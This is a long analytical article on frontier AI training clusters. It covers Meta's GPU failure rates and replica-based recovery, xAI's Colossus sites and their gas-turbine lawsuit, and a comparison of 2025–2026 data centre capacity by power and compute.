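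If that is the source, the figure is probably too pessimistic for Meta's main training jobs. Llama 3's training run used about 16,384 GPUs and failed every 3.1 hours, not every 1.8 hours. Meta had moved its training from a research cluster to production clusters, which it designs for reliability, and the 32,000-GPU job did better still. But a 100,000-GPU cluster has longer links, more layers of switches and perhaps newer, less tested equipment, so failures could increase faster than cluster size.

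Patel and Nishball's assumption that each GPU's network link fails once in five years is also hard to reconcile with Meta's record. In the 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 36 interruptions, or one for every 180 years of GPU time. The gap is very wide, although some of the communication timeouts may also have been network faults, and many brief link failures may never stop a job.

### Losing one copy of the model instead of the whole job

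Llama 3's training software divided the model's parameters and the associated training state among its data-parallel groups. This saved memory, but losing one server destroyed state that no other server held in memory. Salpekar and colleagues instead divide the cluster into replicas, each with a complete copy. In their large test, 98,304 GPUs formed 12 replicas of 8,192, spread over four buildings. When a GPU fails, only its replica has to restart while the other 11 continue.

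Smaller replicas would limit the damage from each failure, but every replica must hold a full copy of the training state in its own memory. The engineers chose 10 to 20 replicas and, to make room, moved some of the state into the servers' ordinary memory, from which a GPU can fetch a gigabyte in about 60 milliseconds.

At the end of each step, GPUs in matching positions in the different replicas exchange gradients. NCCL is poorly suited to this because it fixes a group's members at the start and has the GPUs drive the communication, which makes it hard to add or drop a member. In Meta's replacement, the server's CPU controls which GPUs take part and how errors are handled, while the GPUs still move the data. The replicas pass data around a ring, each sending only to the next, which limits traffic on the crowded links between buildings. In Meta's tests, the replacement was about as fast as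 NCCL and used half as many of the GPU's processing units.

A failure can interrupt an exchange halfway, leaving some replicas with the complete gradients for a step and others without them. The GPUs in each replica therefore check that they all have their complete gradients before changing any parameters. If any do not, the replica discards the gradients and retries the step. A replica that falls behind as a result rejoins the others in the same way as one recovering from a failure.

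Rejoining is difficult because the healthy replicas keep training. Suppose they are about to begin step 100. While they compute it, the returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99 out of their memory. At the end of the step it contributes a gradient of zero, since it has not trained on any data, so the sum of the gradients is exactly what the healthy replicas produced. The returning replica receives this sum, applies it to the state it copied, and ends up with the same parameters as the others.

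The engineers tested this by killing one of the 12 replicas during a run on 98,304 H100s. Each active GPU did about 450 trillion operations a second before the failure, while the other 11 replicas kept running, and after the killed replica returned. That is about 45% of the chip's 16-bit peak, at least as high as Llama 3's utilisation on a sixth as many GPUs.

They put the total stall at about three minutes per failure. In each 18-minute cycle, the cluster trains at full strength for 8 minutes, stalls for 3, and trains with 11 of its 12 replicas for the remaining 7:

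**(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%**

(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68% and not the 80% it reports.)

The measured stalls totaled more than three minutes, with about three minutes when the replica failed and another 100 seconds when it came back. The first stall included 45 seconds from a system that smooths sudden changes in power use and 45 seconds from a software bug. The engineers fixed the bug and found a way around the power delay, but had not yet rerun the test. With the measured stalls, the same calculation gives about 72%.

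Faster detection could help too. Meta's system treats a GPU as failed only after 60 seconds without a signal. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mycroft* that a tracing tool in use at ByteDance detected communication faults within 15 seconds in 90% of cases. Saving 45 seconds per failure would raise Meta's 80% to about 84%.

### Whether the interruptions harm the model

When a replica drops out, that training step uses less text, so the gradient is a slightly noisier estimate of how the parameters should change. The replica later resumes from where it stopped in its data, so the model still trains on all the text once.

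Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 H100s by repeatedly removing replicas while training mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest test, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The training error and the scores on held-out code, reasoning, mathematics and general text fluctuated during the failures, then returned to the same level as in an uninterrupted run. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) while replicas were missing smoothed out the fluctuations.

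The result is encouraging, but the models were tiny compared with those Meta wants to train this way, which have 70 to 900 billion active parameters. The engineers ran only one short experiment at full scale, and it showed no sign of a problem. They acknowledge that extrapolating from 256 GPUs is questionable, but argue that developers routinely choose training settings by extrapolating from smaller runs because almost none can afford repeated tests at full size.

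### Beyond 100,000 GPUs

Lee and colleagues, from American universities and Argonne National Laboratory, simulated a cluster of 600,000 H100s. They assumed a failure every five minutes and an hour for each full restart, so a cluster that relied on checkpoints alone would make almost no progress. Doing every piece of work several times protects against failures, but doing it three times makes training take three times as long.

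In SPARe, each group of GPUs holds a queue containing its own data batch and backup copies of other groups' batches. With no failures, each group computes only the first batch in its queue. After a failure, SPARe reorders the queues so that the surviving groups cover every batch in as few rounds as possible. If one of 9 groups fails, the remaining 8 have to cover 9 batches, which takes two rounds.

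A single failure roughly doubles the work in each step until the next full restart, but even many more failures add little. In the simulations, training took 40 to 50% less time than with simple copying, but still 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures. The 600,000 GPUs would do the work of about 205,000 to 256,000 GPUs that never failed.

Meta's approach avoids the doubling because a step can go ahead without the missing batch, while SPARe requires every step to use all its data. SPARe's simulation also assumes an optimistic tenth of a second to regroup after a failure. Meta's cluster stopped for about three minutes, and would still stop for about 90 seconds with the fixes. If failures came every five minutes, 90-second stalls would take up 30% of the time.

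### What ten times the GPUs buys

ByteDance's 97% is a good benchmark for a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs. If each chip runs at the same speed in a cluster of 100,000 and every failure restarts the whole job, ten times the GPUs gives 10 × 0.44/0.97, or about 4.5 times as much training. Replicas raise the gain to about 8.2 times. Both figures depend heavily on the failure rate, as the table shows for a 10-minute full recovery and a 3-minute stall.

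| Failure interval at 100,000 GPUs | Basis | Full restart: effective time | Full restart: gain over 10,000 GPUs | Replicas: effective time | Replicas: gain over 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues | 44% | 4.5× | 80% | 8.2× |
| 30 minutes | Llama 3's failure rate | 67% | 6.9× | 88% | 9.1× |
| 50 minutes | 32,000-GPU job's failure rate | 80% | 8.2× | 93% | 9.6× |

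Replicas are therefore most valuable if failures are as frequent as Meta fears. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, restarting the whole job after each failure would already achieve 80%.

16,384 GPUs would take about 75 days to perform Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute at Llama 3's speed per GPU and 90% effective time. At 450 trillion operations a second per GPU, 98,304 GPUs would finish in about 23 days with 44% effective time or 12 days with 80%. In 90 days, they could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 44% or 2.8 × 10²⁶ at 80%, which is four or seven times Llama 3's total.

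At 44%, a 98,000-GPU cluster would do only about 1.4 times as much training as a 32,000-GPU cluster at 96%. Running three separate 32,000-GPU jobs at 96% would give the useful output of about 94,000 GPUs, compared with 79,000 for one large job at 80% with replicas. A developer accepts the lower output to finish one very large model sooner.

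## xAI's Colossus: 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, then a gigawatt

In 2024 xAI put 100,000 H100s in one building, a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and named the cluster Colossus. Meta's engineers concluded that a cluster of that size had to occupy several buildings. xAI has since built a much larger site, Colossus 2, about eight miles away. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public four months later, so its filings give chip counts, power figures and rents that most labs keep private.

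### The first 200,000 chips

xAI brought its first 100,000 or so H100s online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and they drew about 130 megawatts. The count depends on when it starts and ends. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a long account of the project from a data centre newsletter, dates the lease on the factory to 22 March 2024 and the opening to July, which fits 122 days. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, shows only 25,000 H100e there on 11 August and the full 100,000 on 2 September. That is 164 days after the lease began, or 131 days after the first visible building work.

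Even 164 days was quick. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt data centre, but that benchmark is for construction on empty land, and xAI started with a finished building.

The second 100,000 chips took 92 days, according to Measured AI. Epoch AI estimates they were online by 17 February 2025, when the site held 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed. Another 30,000 Blackwell GPUs brought the site to 276,000 H100 equivalents in July. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 for part of the autumn because xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and a site can only run as many chips as it can cool.

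Pilz and colleagues put the hardware for the 200,000-chip version at about $7 billion and its power at 300 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates $10.5 billion and 278 megawatts of IT power for the same stage. Epoch's cost figure is probably higher because it covers the whole data centre, not just the hardware.

### Ethernet instead of InfiniBand

An H100 server holds eight GPUs connected by fast links, and data going to GPUs in other servers crosses the cluster's network. Many supercomputers use InfiniBand, a type of network designed for this kind of traffic. For Colossus 1, xAI chose Spectrum-X, Nvidia's AI version of Ethernet, the standard network in ordinary data centres.

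On ordinary Ethernet, several large transfers can land on the same link while other links sit idle. In synchronous training, one late transfer holds up every chip. Spectrum-X spreads traffic over the available paths and slows senders before a link fills up. Each GPU at Colossus 1 has its own 400-gigabit network card, and Nvidia claims that the network delivers 95% of its rated throughput, Measured AI reports. That figure measures network traffic, not how much useful arithmetic the GPUs do, and xAI has published nothing comparable to Meta's failure logs. Nvidia's standard design supports up to 100,000 GPUs, so a cluster of 200,000 needs a custom design, which Nvidia supports up to 512,000.

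As at Meta, the cluster's power use swings sharply. Musk said it changes by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. xAI installed more than 240 Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries) at Colossus 1, which discharge during the spikes, charge during the dips, and supply the site during power cuts.

### Colossus 2

xAI bought a warehouse in south Memphis in February 2025 and began filling it with Blackwell GPUs. The table gives the estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which it last updated on 12 August 2026.

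| Date | Main addition | H100e | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | a third building | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

The first two rows are fairly solid, since SpaceX gave the chip counts and the cooling equipment in satellite images is consistent with them. The June row is more of an inference. SpaceX had announced the expansion as a plan, and Epoch AI concluded that it happened on time based on the site's capacity, which was enough to cool about 850 megawatts and generate about 900.

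The site is probably larger by now. Measured AI reports that xAI, in the court case over the site's power supply, put the number of GPUs there at about 550,000, which would be roughly 1.4 million H100e. That count includes a building just over the Mississippi border that xAI calls Colossus 3 and that Epoch AI appears to treat as part of Colossus 2. An undated Epoch AI overview of all the sites it tracks lists 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, still lists 946 megawatts. Musk has promised about 1.2 million Blackwells at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). That would be about 3 million H100e, twice the highest of these estimates.

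SpaceX reports that the first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days and the second 64. The 91 days can't cover the whole project, because 233 days passed between the first land clearing and the date Epoch AI gives for the cluster coming online. The count may start with the first racks, which were arriving in July 2025.

### Gas turbines and the lawsuit

xAI built faster than the electricity grid could supply it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that generates the region's power, approved 150 megawatts for Colossus 1 in November 2024, and the connection opened in May 2025, eight months after the first 100,000 chips were in place. In the meantime xAI ran gas turbines on the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted about 35 of them from the air in March 2025, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other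 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

Colossus 2 has almost no grid supply. Its power comes from a former Duke Energy plant that xAI bought in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile away across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator accepted that turbines on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary", so xAI could run them for up to a year without an air permit. The fleet grew from 27 turbines to 57 by May 2026 and to 69 by October, according to Infobae's *Avanza la demanda contra xAI de Elon Musk por contaminar* (2026).

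The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that the 57 temporary turbines could emit about 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full capacity. xAI does have a permit for the permanent plant it is building on the same site, which will have 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Its permit application gives potential emissions of 423 tons. Both figures come from interested parties, and Measured AI notes that no court has ruled on the higher one. Much of the gap arises because every turbine in the permanent plant has equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, while only 14 of the 57 temporary ones did.

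The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds, because the military uses Grok. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October 2026. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, as The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports. She has not yet ruled on a request for an injunction. Mississippi has allowed some of the temporary units to run for five more months. If the court shut down the rest before the permanent plant was ready, much of Colossus 2 would have no power.

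### What Grok 3 and Grok 4 needed

On Colossus 1 xAI trained Grok 3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4, which followed in July 2025. Epoch AI has called Grok 4 the largest known training run. The formula from the first section shows how long the cluster would need to reach Epoch AI's estimate for each, at 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak and with no time lost to failures:

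| | 100,000 H100s | 150,000 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 154 days | 103 days | 77 days |
| Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 167 days | 111 days | 84 days |

The estimate for Grok 3 looks high. xAI released the model only 168 days after completing the first 100,000 chips, and part of that time went to post-training and tests. If failures took up a fifth of the time, as Meta calculated for a well-protected cluster of this size, the run would take 192 days on 100,000 chips. It could fit only if xAI added many of the second 100,000 chips early or the chips were more efficient than assumed. A copy of Epoch AI's data on the website *Power & grid demand* lists Grok 3 at 10²⁶·⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²⁶. That would take about 106 days on 100,000 H100s, which fits the schedule much better, and it is still far above 10²⁶.

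Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equal to 51 days on 200,000 chips, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, that chip time yields only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require an average of 57%, well above the roughly 41% that Meta got from the same chip with Llama 3. The two estimates agree if xAI trained in 8-bit arithmetic, because the same speed is only 29% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's statements, "which are often vague".

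It is harder to determine how much of this compute went to reinforcement learning. According to Palazzolo's article in The Information, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, but that ratio doesn't show what share of either model's compute went to reinforcement learning. At the launch, xAI also indicated that Grok 4's pre-training used about as much compute as Grok 3's, and some outside analysts interpreted its chart to mean that reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as pre-training.

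Equal chip time would not mean equal FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. If Grok 4's chip time was split evenly and pre-training ran at 35%, reinforcement learning would account for between an eighth and a little over a third of the total FLOP. The share would also be a little over a third if Grok 4 repeated a pre-training run of about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reached 5 × 10²⁶ in total, leaving 1.8 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning. A reasonable guess is that reinforcement learning took around half of the chip time and at most about a third of the FLOP. Both estimates depend on the analysts' reading of xAI's chart.

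xAI's next model, Grok 5, was training at Colossus 2 when SpaceX filed its prospectus. The 440,000 Blackwells that Epoch AI counted there in August could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, six times its estimate for Grok 4. That is a ceiling, because xAI doesn't use all of them for one job.

### One site, many jobs

SpaceX describes Colossus as the first gigawatt-scale "coherent" AI training cluster, meaning that all the chips can work together as one machine. Its 1.0-gigawatt figure combines Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX calculates it by multiplying the number of installed chips by their rated power, and states that it does not represent actual consumption. The two sites are eight miles apart. Training one model across both is possible, but the filing gives no example of it.

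A single site can also be divided among several jobs. When Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs, xAI reported jobs on "150K+" of them, which left up to a quarter of the site for other work. By 2026 the site contained three types of Nvidia GPU. A synchronous training job that mixes them has to give the slower chips less work or leave the faster ones idle part of the time, so running separate jobs is often simpler.

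In May 2026 xAI stopped using Colossus 1 altogether. Anthropic, a direct competitor, announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, to improve service for its Claude subscribers. A site that xAI built to train one very large model thus became, at least in part, a site for inference, where a server can answer one person's question without waiting for 100,000 other chips. Musk wrote that he could lease it out because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

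SpaceX's prospectus lists Anthropic's rent as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper first two months. The deal covers about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total cost. After the first three months, either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and roughly 100,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, it is renting around 530,000 H100e at about $3.20 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI used a rental price of about $2 an hour for an H100 in its estimate for Grok 4.

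SpaceX also rents GPUs to other companies. Measured AI lists Google, with a contract for about 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, the start-up Reflection AI, and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy in June. Measured AI calculates that SpaceX has leased out more than half of its GPUs. Without the roughly 100,000 Blackwells that Anthropic rents, the 90-day ceiling at Colossus 2 falls from 3 × 10²⁷ to about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other leases lower it further. SpaceX argues that it still has enough capacity for its own models and can take back the leased GPUs later if needed.

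### Whether speed was xAI's advantage

xAI was clearly faster at the start of each project. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimated that xAI had installed 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, work that took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months (at Abilene, Texas). Using existing buildings saved xAI months of construction. Running turbines without permits saved it the wait for a grid connection, and the October rulings have put that part of the method in doubt.

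The lead shrinks once a site is running. The table shows how much capacity four sites added after their first chips came online, using dates from Epoch AI's records and its changelog, *AI data centers updates*.

| Site (main user) | Period | H100e added | H100e added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI and tenants) | October 2025 to June 2026 | 834,000 | 106,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | October 2025 to May 2026 | 668,000 | 90,000 |
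| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | September 2025 to November 2026 | 889,000 | 67,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | June 2025 to October 2026 | 518,000 | 33,000 |

Meta built nearly as fast as xAI. Amazon's New Carlisle site looks slow partly because it opened with 300,000 H100e at once, which the table doesn't show. The dates are also approximate because, according to Epoch AI, satellite images come at irregular intervals and companies define "operational" differently. Some count from the first power draw, others from the day the chips start computing.

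xAI's two leads in computing capacity each lasted only four or five months, about the time a developer needs for one large training run. New Carlisle passed Colossus 1 in June 2025, four months after Colossus 1 had reached 200,000 chips. Colossus 2 passed a million H100e around June 2026, and Abilene did the same on 1 November.

xAI may have a more lasting advantage in cost. SpaceX put the construction cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt in a draft of its prospectus, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, and then removed the figure, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. Morningstar calculated from this that Anthropic's rent repays SpaceX's investment in under a month. But $2.7 million per megawatt comes to only about $5,000 per GPU, so it must leave out the chips, which make up most of the cost. By Epoch AI's estimates,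 Colossus 1 and 100,000 Blackwells cost roughly $22 billion including the chips. Anthropic's rent would take about 17 months to cover that, before electricity and staff.

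## The sites of 2025 and 2026: several hundred thousand GPUs each

xAI ran the world's largest AI site in late 2024 and does so again now, but in between it lost the lead for a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all held the record during that time. The table lists each new record that Epoch AI dates up to May 2026, followed by its later estimates for Colossus 2.

| Date | Largest site | Main user | H100e |
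|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska (Google) | Google DeepMind | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Meta | 490,000 |
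| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI and tenants | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI and tenants | 1,475,000 |

### How fast the record grows

Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the records up to May 2026 and got growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. The fit uses only about ten points, each with its own error. Epoch AI expects a record site's true size to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time. To see how much such errors matter, it randomly shifted the sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the curve each time. The middle 90% of the growth rates ran from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. The central figure has held up so far, since extending the curve to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.46 million H100e, almost exactly the latest estimate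 for Colossus 2.

Pilz and colleagues found slower growth, 2.5 times a year from 2019 to early 2025. They tracked 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, while Epoch AI follows only the largest. In their data, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year.

Most of the acceleration since then comes from using more chips. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s, and two years later Colossus 2 had about 550,000 Blackwells. Chip count therefore grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and speed per chip by about 1.6. Number format does not explain the acceleration, because a Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Some of the acceleration may come from definitions, since Pilz and colleagues counted only systems on one contiguous campus, while Epoch AI also combines neighbouring campuses.

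Power has grown more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. The rest of the growth in compute, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more arithmetic per watt.

### What "140 times GPT-4's cluster" mixes together

When Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million H100e in June 2026, it had about 140 times the capacity of GPT-4's 2022 cluster. The latest estimate of its capacity would raise that to nearly 190 times. The number of chips grew only about 18-fold by June, from 25,000 to 440,000. The rest of the increase came from faster chips, since each Blackwell is about eight times as fast as an A100.

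The comparison is also between one cluster and a whole site. OpenAI reportedly used all 25,000 chips for one training run, but xAI shares Colossus 2 with tenants and divides the rest among several jobs. Epoch AI estimates that such sites typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The multiple also depends on numerical precision. If H100s run at 8 bits and A100s at 16, GPT-4's cluster is equivalent to only 4,000 H100s and the multiple doubles to about 280.

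Training runs have grown much less than sites. Grok 4 took about 23 times GPT-4's compute.

### New Carlisle: Amazon's own chips, for Anthropic

New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, a collaboration between Amazon and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the site's capacity at 818,000 H100e and its IT power at 1,037 megawatts, with no Nvidia GPUs. Amazon fills the site with Trainium2, a chip it designed. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI counted 300,000 H100e there at the time, so each Trainium2 is equivalent to about 0.6 of an H100.

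Seven buildings were running in June 2025 and 16 by March 2026. These dates are less certain than those for other sites because Amazon's buildings have no outdoor cooling equipment to count in satellite images. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete. For buildings 17 and 18 it added four more months because a satellite photograph from June 2026 showed unfinished equipment around them, giving an estimated start date of 19 October.

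Those two buildings added 132,000 H100e and only 127 megawatts, far more computing power per megawatt than the first 16 buildings provide. Epoch AI uses the same ratio for the Trainium3 chips it expects in the site's 2028 expansion, so it probably assumed Trainium3 here too. If Amazon installed Trainium2 instead, the site would have about 780,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's $39.3 billion cost estimate for New Carlisle also relies on a general price of $38 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI applies to nearly every site regardless of its chips. The estimate would therefore miss any savings from Amazon's use of its own chips.

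Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips by late October 2025 and that Rainier spans three states. About half of those chips were therefore outside Indiana, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of two Amazon sites in Mississippi. "Running" could mean training or serving users, so it is unclear from the report how much of New Carlisle is used for training.

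### Fairwater: two Microsoft sites

Microsoft uses the name Fairwater for sites in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The Atlanta site opened with 370,000 H100e in October 2025 and doubled by June 2026. Epoch AI now lists it at 769,000 H100e and 636 megawatts. The Wisconsin site reached about 450,000 H100e in April 2026. Together they have about 1.2 million H100e, more than any single American site except Colossus 2.

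Microsoft mostly uses Nvidia GPUs. If all the GPUs at Fairwater are Nvidia Blackwells, the Atlanta site has about 300,000 and the Wisconsin site about 180,000. Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of each site but doesn't say how the chips are divided between them. It also doesn't link a particular model to either site, so Fairwater's role in training is mostly inferred from its design and tenants.

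The Wisconsin site will be the larger of the two. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 2,263 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028, the most of any planned site it tracks. Microsoft paused construction of its second phase in January 2025.

### Abilene: a million H100e for OpenAI

OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips, grew from about 130,000 H100e in September 2025 to 1,019,000 on 1 November 2026, with 824 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI counts 302,400 Blackwell Ultra GPUs there. The remaining capacity corresponds to about 100,000 earlier Blackwells, for a total of roughly 400,000 GPUs. Together they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, more than 120 times GPT-4's training compute.

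The last step, from 764,000 to 1,019,000, may reflect a scheduled date passing rather than a new observation. In June 2026, Epoch AI was already projecting that Abilene would reach a million H100e on 1 November, and its automatic changelog recorded the increase on that day.

Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, is working on an expansion there for Microsoft, and Epoch AI lists the expansion separately. In June, Epoch AI projected that the expansion would have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. If OpenAI rented that capacity from Microsoft, as it does elsewhere, the figure for the original site would be less than half of OpenAI's total capacity at Abilene.

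### Prometheus: the site that trained Muse Wonder

Meta has named models that it trained at Prometheus, its site in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta used the site's first phase to train the Muse models, including Muse Wonder, the frontier model it released in October 2026. Two years earlier the site was an ordinary data centre that handled web traffic. It now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a mix of older data centres, new AI buildings and quickly erected temporary-style structures, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs.

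Epoch AI puts Prometheus at 770,000 H100e and 676 megawatts. A version of the same ranking from a few days earlier in November left Prometheus out of the top five, which implies an estimate below 637,000 H100e.

According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, the site uses two generations of hardware. The GB200 racks came first and spread each group of 72 GPUs over two cabinets, while the newer GB300 racks fit all 72 into one. Nvidia's Rubin will come next. Eight GPUs in each group are spares that can replace failed ones. If Meta trains on the other 64, a ninth of the site's rated 770,000 H100e is in reserve, leaving about 684,000 for training.

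Lee and colleagues also published reliability figures for the Muse Wonder runs. Goodput, roughly effective training time, was above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning. The jobs ran for about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. The same measure works out at about 51,000 for Llama 3 and about 83,000 for Meta's later 32,000-GPU job. Blackwells at Prometheus therefore failed slightly more often than H100s did in 2024, but each did far more work per hour, so the jobs completed more training operations between interruptions. Later fixes have raised the interval above 54,000 GPU-hours.

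Meta did not give the number of GPUs in the run, but these figures allow a rough guess. If every interruption required a full restart of 10 minutes, 85% goodput would require at least 67 minutes between interruptions. At 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, that limits the job to about 42,000 GPUs. Meta has also tested a replica method on 98,304 H100s, in which most of the cluster keeps training through a failure. With that method, a job of nearly 120,000 GPUs could reach the same goodput. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta can isolate and restart a single replica at Prometheus, which makes the higher figure possible. Both guesses assume that recovery takes as long as it did on H100s and that interruptions cause all the lost goodput.

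Even 120,000 Blackwells would be well short of the whole site, which had about 190,000 of them in March 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Ranking by power and ranking by compute

Colossus 2 now leads in both power and compute. In another late-November version of Epoch AI's ranking, it led in compute but New Carlisle still led in power, because chips differ in how much arithmetic they do per megawatt.

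| Site | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Computing power per megawatt differs by no more than 10% among the four sites with Nvidia chips, and is about a third lower at New Carlisle. Google's newest TPUs provide more per megawatt than the chips at any of these sites. Epoch AI counts 125,600 of them at Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses. They are equal to 293,000 H100e on 210 megawatts, or about 1,400 H100e per megawatt.

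The ranking of planned sites also depends on whether they are compared by power or compute. Fairwater Wisconsin has the most projected power, at 2,263 megawatts, but OpenAI's site in New Mexico has the most projected compute, with 1,750 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e there in late 2028, while Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* gives 4.5 million for Wisconsin by 2030. Wisconsin probably needs more power for less compute because its chips are older, as Microsoft began installing them in early 2026.

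For training, compute is the better guide, although a wrong guess about the chips affects only the compute ranking.

### Training one model across several sites

A developer with chips at several sites can in principle use them all for one training run. As in Meta's multi-building clusters, each copy of the model stays in one place and only gradients travel between sites. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own chips, so it sends only one combined set over the long link, however many chips it has.

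For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that set is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it would take 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits a second and 0.016 seconds over a petabit link. By comparison, a training step in Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs took about 20 seconds. Distance adds little delay, since light takes about half a millisecond to travel through 100 kilometres of fibre.

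Prometheus is the clearest attempt to do this at large scale. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (February 2026) described backend aggregation, a layer of network equipment that joins the networks of separate data centres, including some in different regions. Hardwareluxx reports that the links have a total capacity in the petabit range and that some of the buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart. Large buffers in the switches absorb bursts of data. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* had described a similar plan to put Meta's own campuses and leased ones on a single network.

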